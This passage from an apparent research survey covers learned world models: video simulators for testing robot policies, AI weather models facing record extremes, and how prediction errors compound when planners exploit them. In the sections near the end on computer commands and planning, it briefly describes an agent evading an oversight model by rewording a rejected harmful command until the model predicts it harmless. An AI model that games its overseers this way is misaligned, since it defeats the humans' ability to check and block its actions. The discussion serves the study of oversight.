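Robotics provides the most favorable evidence for video models. Testing a robot's policy on real hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers run the policy inside a video model instead. The policy chooses an action, the model generates what the robot's cameras would see next, and the policy responds to those images.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned the Veo 2 video model on robot recordings and used it to test eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

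The rankings also held up in less familiar scenes. The team edited the starting images to add colored background cloths, soft toys or new objects to pick up, then recreated the scenes with real props. For its best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect the success rate least, the cloths more, and the new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. Different policies were harder to rank on new objects because they all did badly.

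The simulator also revealed some unsafe behavior. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The real robot did the same when the team set up these scenes with props. The simulator can therefore find real hazards, but the team gives no figure for how many it misses. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the simulator had trouble simulating contact with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

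Newer simulators rank policies well too. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a leaderboard based on real trials of eight policies, and the match improved with more simulated trials. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates for six policies correlated at 0.983. This simulator received the robot's whole sequence of actions instead of letting the policy react to generated images. The description suggests that the actions came from the real sessions. If so, they may have revealed some outcomes, since a robot that drops an object often reaches for it again.

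Estimates of absolute success rates are less dependable, and they can be too high or too low. *GroundedDream* (2026) finds that two simulators systematically overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, and that models trained mainly on successful demonstrations tend to overestimate it. This is because such data rarely show what happens after a bad grasp. But a model tested in *PrimeSim* (2026) underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The paper's own simulator ranked eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. Both papers compared their results with a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

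Training on failures can reduce the optimism. The model in *DreamTrue* (2026) learned from examples of altered actions, which cut its average error in estimating success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Its predecessor had often shown the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Recognizing individual failures is harder than estimating how often they happen. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that a repaired model identified 70 percent of failures, up from 53 percent, with false alarms on 10 percent of successes. It made these predictions three quarters of the way through episodes that were in its training data.

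*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulators predict how and when policies fail. For example, a real robot may drop a cloth while the simulated one reaches for the wrong object. Both count as failures, so the success rates agree, but a developer who trusted the simulation would fix the wrong problem. Across seven simulators in one set of tasks, the predicted frequencies of planning and execution failures were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the simulator that best tracked success rates poorly predicted the stage at which each policy would fail.

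The researchers also moved, turned or resized objects until a policy that usually succeeded began to fail. In the same set of tasks, 95 percent of the simulators' responses understated the change in success rate. A small error could cause this, such as predicting that failures begin when a basket has moved 12 centimeters instead of 10. But someone using the simulator to decide how far the basket can safely move would still get the wrong answer.

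### Which built-in physics helps

The clearest successes came from graph simulators, which handled larger scenes and new shapes because they model local interactions between particles. They fail when the interaction itself changes, as with a new material, or when an influence travels further in one step than the messages passed between connected particles. With ten rounds of messages per step, a particle can't respond in that step to anything more than ten connections away.

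Symmetry gives a stricter guarantee for a narrower set of changes. The 2020 simulator uses the distances and directions between particles, not their absolute positions. If a whole scene moves a kilometer to the left, walls included, the inputs and predicted accelerations stay exactly the same. A version that Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained with absolute positions was clearly less accurate. But leaving out absolute positions assumes that location doesn't affect the motion, which would be wrong if, for example, a fan were blowing in one corner and the designers hadn't added it as an input.

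Conservation laws can also be built into a model. If a model always makes the forces between two particles equal and opposite, it conserves total momentum whatever the network has learned. The 2020 simulator does not enforce this. Such constraints can help, as the pendulum experiments suggested, but they rule out only some errors. Two balls can leave a collision in many ways with the same total momentum, so a model can conserve momentum and still predict the wrong outcome. And a model that keeps mechanical energy constant will be wrong about a real pendulum slowed by friction.

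Designers can go further and supply the equations. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) describes a model with the equations of rigid-body motion built in, so that training only has to estimate physical quantities. The program in *Video-Coder* (2026) instead writes a rough animation, using a physics engine where needed, and a video model fills in the appearance. This raised one video model's average score for physical plausibility by 24 points, to 78 percent. However, CogVideoX-1.5 scored 77 percent without such help, and a version of it came last in *What-If World*. A high plausibility score is therefore weak evidence that a model responds correctly to changes.

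Computer files have a kind of locality too. Deleting the contents of one folder normally doesn't affect the others, no matter how many there are. Windows junctions, which link one folder to another, break this pattern. A model that represented the disk as a graph could account for junctions only if its designers included them as connections, in addition to those between folders and their own contents.

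## How do AI weather models handle weather they have never seen?

Weather is an unusually good test of whether learned dynamics models extrapolate. The records cover the whole globe for decades, and forecasts can be checked against new observations every day and compared with those from physics-based models. Operators don't control the weather, so their decisions can't confound the records. Extreme events also regularly exceed anything in a place's history.

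Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, describes the state of the atmosphere with 20 variables, such as temperature and wind, at points about 28 kilometers apart. It learns to predict the state six hours later, so a five-day forecast is a rollout of 20 steps.

### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

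In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly by training FourCastNet without strong storms. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the records. Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their center is lower, so the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the training data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above.

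A control dataset left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. Two more datasets each left out the strong storms of only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks from scratch on each of these datasets and five on the full data. They then tested the networks on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

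The networks trained on the full data or the control dataset forecast these storms fairly well, but somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong tropical storms, each storm intensified to about the strongest level in the training data and then almost stopped intensifying. If a storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

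Nothing in such a forecast reveals the error, because a Category 3 storm is plausible. The usual scores didn't reveal it either, because these networks did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker storms and even on the paths of the strongest storms.

The models' training data still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, from large mid-latitude storms, but these examples did not help the models with tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapor, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

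Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Networks trained without one ocean's strong storms still predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, and many of their forecasts put the pressure well below 970 hectopascals. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 storms. They did worse than those networks overall, perhaps because their training data included fewer strong storms.

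The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because newer models cost much more to retrain. They expect those models to have the same weakness because they learn in the same basic way, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Dubai's rain had fallen elsewhere

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, an average of 60 millimeters of rain fell in 12 hours across a 100-kilometer square around the city. The highest average for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 millimeters. Yet GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecast 55 millimeters five days ahead and about 41 millimeters eight days ahead.

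*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations for how an AI model could forecast Dubai's unprecedented storm. In extrapolation, the model works out what a stronger storm would do from weaker storms. In translocation, it applies what it learned from equally strong storms of the same kind in other places. The training data contained many storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with the same mechanism and at least as much rain as Dubai's. The heaviest brought 126 millimeters in 12 hours.

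To look for extrapolation, the researchers examined five of the heaviest storms of this kind from 2020 to 2023. Each brought at least 90 millimeters in 12 hours, which was within the range of the training data. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimeters. Because GraphCast underestimated storms within its training range, there is little reason to expect good forecasts of storms beyond that range.

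Part of this shortfall may come from blurring. Training penalizes a slightly misplaced downpour twice, once for forecasting rain where none fell and again for missing it where it did, so it favors smooth forecasts with low peaks. FuXi, another AI model, forecast about 25 millimeters for Dubai five days ahead but 44 millimeters one day ahead. FuXi could therefore exceed the local maximum, and blurring probably explains most of the error in its five-day forecast. Blurring could also hide some of a model's ability to extrapolate.

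The evidence for translocation is weaker here than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining GraphCast without the other storms would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead showed that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on input from much of the globe. This identifies which present conditions affect the forecast, but not which past storms GraphCast learned from to make it.

### Two verdicts on record-breaking heat

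*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) looked at far more events. It counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a grid point fell outside the range for that point and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heat wave can set records at many neighboring points.

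Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. But for record-breaking temperatures, HRES was more accurate than both of them and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The advantage also grew with the margin by which the old record was broken, because the AI models' errors increased almost in proportion to that margin, as if their forecasts were capped near the old maximum, while HRES's errors increased much less.

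The AI models also tended to miss the same records, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Agreement among several such models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

All three models belong to what Leonardo Olivetti, an outside researcher, called an older generation (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). They were trained to minimize squared error, so each gives a single forecast that averages the possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that it is unfair to compare such an average with HRES, which is a single simulation.

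Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. A model that forecasts the average will predict 40, so it will never predict a record on such a day. A single simulation that produces one of the two outcomes at random will predict a record half the time, even though it contains no more information about which one will occur.

This explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. On days that reach 42 degrees, the forecast of 40 is always 2 degrees too low. The random simulation is either exactly right or 4 degrees too low, so its average error is the same and its root-mean-square error is larger. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on record days. It may have had better information about those days, tended to forecast temperatures that were too high, or benefited from being compared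 with data from its own forecasting system.

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. They tested two newer models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN, against the European centre's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The table gives the share of heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, as a range across lead times from 12 hours to five days. It also shows how much each system improved on the physics ensemble's score for predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur.

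| | Records hotter than every forecast | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| Physics ensemble with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% |

The physics ensemble missed so many records because its forecasts were too close together. A statistical correction alone reduced the misses, but the AI models still gave better probabilities.

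The ranking depends partly on which dataset is used as the reference. ERA5 contains 622,799 records for 2022 and the European centre's operational data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The results above use the operational data. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models no longer had a consistent advantage, and at some lead times the physics ensemble better predicted whether records would occur. The AI models again did better when compared against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast.

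Neither study isolates extrapolation, because both define record-breaking weather by location. A temperature that breaks the July record in London is ordinary in the Sahara, so a model's training data may include similar heat elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating. Their results show only that any such trouble didn't make the AI models worse than the physics ensemble at forecasting record heat in 2022.

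### Why hurricane forecasts are so good

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3, a newer relative of FourCastNet, on 178 tropical cyclones. Each ensemble predicts many possible positions for a storm, and it scores well if those positions are concentrated where the storm went. Of the 178 storms, 147 could be scored this way. Among the 41 from 2025, FGN beat the physics ensemble on about 90 percent, and GenCast beat it on 78 percent. Among the 106 from 2021 to 2023, an earlier version of GenCast beat it on 68 percent, and FourCastNet 3 on 58 percent.

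FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble's average stayed within 10 percent of the reference. Both models first trained on ERA5, which also underestimates these winds. But the models preserved the relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data.

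AI models have also done well in daily use. The US National Hurricane Center ranks Google DeepMind's hurricane model among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry reported that through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

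This success is compatible with FourCastNet's failure because most hurricanes resemble earlier ones. Decades of training data include many strong storms, some of them in other oceans. The large-scale winds that steer a hurricane are also not rare, even when the hurricane is, and FourCastNet predicted paths well without being trained on any strong tropical storms. The removal experiment tested the model on storms stronger than any in its training data, anywhere in the world. A typical season may not include such a storm, and one bad forecast would hardly change the season's average.

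### A warmer world

A climate emulator is an AI model of the atmosphere that can simulate decades of weather. Researchers would like to use emulators to predict the climate under different forcing, meaning the outside influences that drive it, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. This is harder than forecasting an unusual storm because the conditions that govern all the weather have changed, possibly enough to cross a tipping point.

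*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) tested two emulators on past warming. ACE2 learns everything from data, while NeuralGCM calculates large-scale motion from physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest. The researchers ran each model 37 times over the years 1981 to 2014 and checked whether the observed trends fell within the range of trends the runs produced.

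Both models reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic. They also did better than physics models on the upper atmosphere in the tropics, where physics models warm too fast. But both underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the US Southwest and failed to capture drying in arid regions, though they generally came closer than the physics models. According to the paper's results, physics models captured the trend in extreme heat in the Southwest, but according to its list of key points, they didn't.

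These tests provide little evidence of how the models would perform in a different climate. Most of the years were in the models' training data, and the researchers supplied the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, which probably explains much of the success in the Arctic. NeuralGCM doesn't take greenhouse gases as an input, so it can respond to them only through the sea temperatures supplied to it.

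Other researchers change the conditions given to an emulator, for example by making the seas 2 to 4 degrees warmer, and observe how it responds. Nobody has measured such a world, so they have to compare the response with that of a physics model, which may also be wrong. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) cautions that an emulator can forecast well and reproduce today's climate statistics but still respond incorrectly to a change in forcing.

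Their own experiment shows that rare events are difficult even in an unchanging climate. They trained an emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physics model that needs so little compute that they could run it 50,000 times for comparison. On its own, the emulator misestimated how often week-long heat waves occur, even those expected about once a decade.

The same emulator worked well for steering the physics model. The researchers started 400 PlaSim simulations and paused them at intervals. Each time, the emulator forecast which simulations were likely to produce a heat wave, and an algorithm copied those and dropped others, keeping track of the probabilities. This gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, with up to about a hundred times less computation for the rarest ones. The emulator only had to rank the simulations, because PlaSim produced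 the heat waves.

Researchers can also use learned models to search for dangerous situations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM to look for small changes to the weather in September 2022 that would have sent Hurricane Fiona toward the US East Coast instead of Canada. They found a combination of changes that produced a stronger storm than Hurricane Sandy, which devastated that coast in 2012. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size came close. The method doesn't show how likely such a storm is, and the model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

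### From weather to computer commands

The most encouraging result for overseeing AI agents is that weather models can learn from events elsewhere. Similarly, a model might predict a harm that has never happened on one company's computers if it has seen the same harm on another's. The harm would probably have to happen through the same mechanism, though. Training on winter storms didn't help FourCastNet predict hurricanes, and examples of agents deleting the wrong folder by name may not help a model predict deletion through a Windows junction, even though the same files are lost either way.

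Other systems could give the same false reassurance as FourCastNet. A model that has seen only minor damage may predict minor damage from a catastrophic command. An overseer could instead use the model as Lancelin and colleagues did, to choose which tests to run, and then try those commands on a copy of the disk to see what happens. But if the model wrongly ranks a command as harmless, the overseer might never test it.

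Other advantages of weather forecasting don't carry over to overseeing agents. The laws of physics are the same everywhere and every year, while a software update can change what a command does. No established equations predict how a company's servers and staff will respond to an agent's actions. The atmosphere doesn't react to forecasts, but an agent that wanted to get a harmful command approved could look for one that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Every forecast can also be checked against the weather that follows, but if an overseer blocks a command, nobody sees what it would have done.

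## What happens to prediction errors in long rollouts and in planning?

FourCastNet's five-day weather forecasts are rollouts of 20 steps, so an error in the first prediction can affect the other 19. Whether it fades, persists or grows depends largely on the system. Planning adds a separate problem, because a planner that compares many predicted results tends to choose actions whose predicted results are better than their actual results.

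### How errors grow

A model learns from real recorded states, but in a rollout its inputs are its own slightly wrong predictions. Small errors can carry the rollout into states unlike any in the training data, where predictions get worse and the rollout drifts further. Graph simulators and orbit networks were trained with noise added to their inputs to prepare them for this. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the same drift in language models that simulate an environment for an agent in training. As the agent explores states that the simulator never learned about, the simulated responses diverge from those of any real environment.

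Errors can grow even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose every single prediction is off by at most ε, and the real system multiplies the difference between two states by at most L at each step. The error after k + 1 steps is then at most the old error times L, plus a new error:

e(k+1) ≤ L e(k) + ε

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to prove that the error after k steps is at most

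ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

How fast errors can grow depends heavily on L, as in the three water tanks that produced identical logs. With the controller off, L is 0.5 for the tank that drains, 1 for the tank that keeps its level and 1.5 for the tank that overflows. After ten steps, the error is at most about 2ε in the first tank, 10ε in the second and 113ε in the third. In a chaotic system, small errors also grow exponentially on average, and they level off only when the predicted state is unrelated to the real one.

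Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on simulated systems that differed in stability. The error soon leveled off in stable systems but diverged in systems close to instability. The system affected the error more than the network type or training method did. Model design still matters, however. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the error of one model that predicted each state only from the previous state grew exponentially, while the errors of three others grew much less. When the task was to predict a spinning object, the error fell once the object came to rest. A developer therefore has to measure how far ahead a particular model stays usable on a particular system.

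### Errors that don't fade

Computers mostly have discrete states. A file either exists or doesn't, so an error about whether it exists can't shrink gradually, as small errors do in a stable continuous system. If a model wrongly predicts that a command will delete a file, its later predictions about that file will probably be wrong too, until another command creates or deletes it.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a prediction error by a language world model of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent tried to put down a tissue box and failed, but the model recorded the box as gone from the agent's inventory. Everything the model predicted afterwards was consistent with that mistake. The agent completed the task in the model's simulation, but the same actions failed in the real ALFWorld.

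*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect predictions about software. Four language models received the source code of a small program, such as a bank ledger or a file system, along with some past requests and responses. Zhang then changed one symbol in the code or one stored value and asked the models to predict the responses to 40 further requests. The main score counts only the responses that the change affected. A predictor that ignored the change would get 76 percent of all responses right but none of the affected ones.

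The models predicted 54 to 62 percent of the affected responses correctly when given the correct responses to earlier requests. When given their own earlier predictions instead, they got only 25 to 33 percent right, and they predicted all 40 responses correctly in at most 1.2 percent of cases. They did about as badly when given no responses to the earlier requests, so most of the drop seems to come from the lack of correct responses rather than from the mistakes in their earlier predictions. All four models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

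Language models trained for a particular environment can drift much less. In *From Word to World* (2025), which covered three text environments, 91 to 96 percent of the multi-step plans made inside such models also worked in the real environment. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) checked predicted states over long rollouts. The pass rate fell from 96.8 percent in the first five steps to 91.7 percent after step 25 for one type of model, and from 96.1 to 89.4 percent for another.

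A common rough calculation assumes that each step is right with probability 99 percent and that errors are independent. The chance of 100 correct steps in a row is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, under the same formula, small improvements in per-step accuracy make much longer error-free runs possible. The chance of an error-free run falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, but after about 693 steps at 99.9 percent.

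The calculation is too pessimistic when rollouts can recover from errors. Suppose a correct prediction of the state has a 1 percent chance of becoming wrong at each step, and a wrong one has a 10 percent chance of becoming correct again, for example because a later command overwrites the file it got wrong. Only 37 percent of 100-step rollouts will contain no errors, but about 91 percent will be correct at the end. Errors may also cluster. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a language model's reliability depends on a small number of important decisions instead of on every word equally. If a model makes ten errors in every tenth 100-step rollout and none in the others, it is still 99 percent accurate per step, but 90 percent of its rollouts contain no errors.

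But errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running total of numbers and inserted mistakes into the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models became at later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

### What a 1 percent error can do to a plan's value

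To compare plans, a planner must reduce each predicted trajectory to a single number. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, this number is the value, the sum of all future rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by gᵗ. The discount g is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 100 when g = 0.99.

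The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a model's estimate of this value can be from the truth. Let d be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, whatever the current state and action. (This is the total-variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities.) For a fixed policy and known rewards, the error in value at any state has two sources:

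1. The model misplaces up to a share d of the probability. The values of the states involved differ by at most 1/(1 − g), so this contributes at most gd/(1 − g).
2. Even for the correct next state, the model's value may be off by as much as D, the largest error at any state. This lies one step ahead, so it contributes at most gD.

Therefore D ≤ gd/(1 − g) + gD, which gives

D ≤ gd/(1 − g)².

For g = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the limit is 99 out of a maximum value of 100. Guaranteeing that the model is never more than 1 percent wrong about the next step therefore puts almost no limit on the error in its estimate of a plan's value.

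Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is too loose. The derivation lets the model misplace another 1 percent at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of the probability. Their own limit is

1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − d)),

or about 50 in this example, and they prove that no lower limit holds for every system. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while a server is running, and each step has a 1 percent chance of destroying the server for good. The real value is about 50. A model that leaves out this risk predicts 100.

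Most errors do far less damage, because they don't confuse a running server with a destroyed one. If the states that the model confuses differ in value by 1 instead of 100, the same derivation limits the error to about 1. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and errors in states that the policy rarely reaches have little effect. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that uses the model's average error over the states the policy visits in the model, instead of its worst error anywhere. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A model that cannot predict the static scores badly on prediction but can still value every plan correctly.

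These reasons for optimism apply to a policy chosen without regard to the model's errors. Dann and colleagues warn that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which an agent trained in the model can learn to visit repeatedly.

### Why planners pick favorable errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans using a model whose errors in valuing them are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Because the plans are equally good, the one with the highest predicted value is the one the model overestimates most. That overestimate averages about 2.5s for 100 plans and about 3.2s for 1,000. If every plan is worth 50 and s is 4, the best of 100 will appear to be worth about 60 on average. Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimizer's curse. Tests on randomly chosen plans would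 not reveal it, because the average error on those plans would be zero.

Choosing by predicted value can still be worthwhile when the plans differ in quality. If the plans' true values and the prediction errors are both normally distributed with the same variance, half of the chosen plan's predicted lead over the average plan is real. A longer search then finds better plans on average, although the planner overestimates their values by more.

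A longer search can do harm when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 90% of plans resemble the training data and are worth 0, while the other 10% are unfamiliar and are worth −5. The model's errors in estimating these values average zero for both kinds of plan, but their standard deviation is 1 for familiar plans and 5 for unfamiliar ones. A planner that compares ten plans will choose an unfamiliar one about one time in ten. A planner that compares 1,000 will almost always choose an unfamiliar one, because the highest estimate will be about 7.5 among the 100 unfamiliar plans and only about 3.2 among the 900 familiar ones.

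An overseer can face the same problem without doing any planning. If an agent keeps rewriting a rejected command until the model predicts no harm, the agent has in effect searched for a command that passes.

### Planners that search too long

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that longer searches often made plans worse. In one of their tasks, a simulated agent has to go through a door to reach a position shown in a goal image. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions in the world model and keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal. It then samples 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers carried out the planner's plan after each round. Success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 percent after 30, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. When they extended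 the search to 60 rounds, 28 percent of plans worked.

The researchers tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round, compared with at most 8 percent in the other six. These failures were hard to detect from the models' predictions. On the two tasks where the researchers checked, the predicted distance to the goal separated failing plans from working ones barely better than chance. The predicted final scenes of the failing plans also nearly always resembled real scenes.

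In the door task, the planner was exploiting a mistake in the training data. The agent moved twice as far per action in the images as in the recorded positions. The model had normal error on held-out data, but it underestimated how far actions would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent.

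More search helps if the model's predictions are accurate enough to distinguish good plans from bad ones. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, made a planner's search four times larger. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, this raised successes with one world model from 62 to 70 out of 96. On robot-arm tasks, successes with a model of the same type fell from 45 to 43 out of 112. With a second model, successes on the robot-arm tasks rose from 27 to 34, but this increase may have been due to chance.

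The planner's measure of distance to the goal did not cause the failures on the robot-arm tasks. Jia and colleagues found that it ranked a success above a failure 94 percent of the time when applied to the real results of the plans, but only 54 percent of the time when applied to the model's predictions of those results, where guessing would give 50. In a later test on 168 new tasks, averaging the 30 most relevant demonstrations, without using a model, solved 127. Letting a world model choose one of the 30 solved at most 87. Averaging also put the object in the right place more often than the model's choice did, so its lead did not come only from placing the robot's hand. But averaging solved only 13 tasks when the demonstrations were selected without using the hand's target position.

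### Keeping planners away from the errors

The simplest remedy is to carry out part of a plan, observe the real result, and plan again. In the door task, a planner that searched for only ten rounds but could make a second plan succeeded 88 percent of the time. *From Word to World* reports that in one environment, starting rollouts from real search results raised the share of successful plans from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. Planning again doesn't help if the first part of the plan does something irreversible.

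Another remedy is to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start many short rollouts from states the agent has visited, instead of a few long ones from the beginning of a task. They train the policy on these rollouts, use it to collect new data and retrain the model. Their first performance guarantee was so pessimistic that it was strongest for rollouts of zero steps. They then measured how the model's error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. This justified short rollouts. The resulting agents learned faster than those trained with earlier model-based methods and performed as well as the best agents trained without a model.

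Short rollouts don't show delayed harm, such as the effect of deleting logs that someone will need next month. The planner has to estimate the value of everything after the last step, and this estimate can be wrong. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a case where training never corrects the estimates for states that only appear at the end of rollouts. The agent can then badly overrate those states even if the dynamics model is perfect. The paper recommends longer rollouts that stop when the model becomes too uncertain.

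Uncertainty can also count against a plan. MOPO, a method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MOPO*, learns from fixed records and replaces each reward r with

r − λu

where u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with 1,000 plans, subtracting twice the standard deviation of each plan's error would reduce the best unfamiliar plan from 7.5 to −2.5 and the best familiar one from 3.2 to 1.2, so the planner would choose the familiar plan.

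Yu and colleagues prove that if the error estimate u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized value in the model can't exceed its real value. The agent therefore can't overrate a bad policy, though it may reject a good one. In the general case, with rewards of at most 1, the proof needs λ = g/(1 − g), which is 99 when g = 0.99. An estimated error of 0.01 would then subtract 0.99 from the reward at each step, which is almost the maximum reward, so this guarantee is about as cautious as the simulation lemma.

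In practice nobody knows the true error, so MOPO estimates it from the spread of outcomes that its networks predict. It still outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on two tasks that differed from those in the records. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a similar penalty to train policies for real robots.

Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several models separately on the same data, called an ensemble, and treating disagreement among them as a sign of error. This method misses mistakes that all the models share, as the AI weather models tended to do on record-breaking days. When Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five versions of the model in the door task, success rose from 39 to only 61 percent, presumably because all five had learned from the same mislabeled data.

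One proposed remedy checks whether a plan is consistent with its predicted result. A small network infers from pairs of successive states the total movement that the actions between them commanded. If this differs from what the plan commands, the planner penalizes the plan. The check raised success in the door task to 76 percent without correcting the data. It didn't significantly help any of the planners that had rarely lost good plans, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 percent.

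All of these methods leave the faulty model unchanged, but new data can correct it. Carrying out the plans that exploit an error produces examples of what really happens. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner learned to exploit false predictions that a cube would attach to a robot arm after the gripper missed it. The researchers collected data with that planner, retrained the world model on it, then retrained the planner. On the harder problems, success rose from 83 to 89 percent with one world model and from 67 to 85 percent with another. The first model predicted far fewer false grasps after retraining, but the researchers could not say when the planner would find new errors to exploit.

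Dann and colleagues propose searching for such errors deliberately, by finding policies whose value in the model differs most from their real value and collecting data in the states those policies visit. In simple control tasks, this made prediction errors 1.5 to 2.2 times smaller in the regions that mattered most for planning.

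## How well do language models predict the result of an action?

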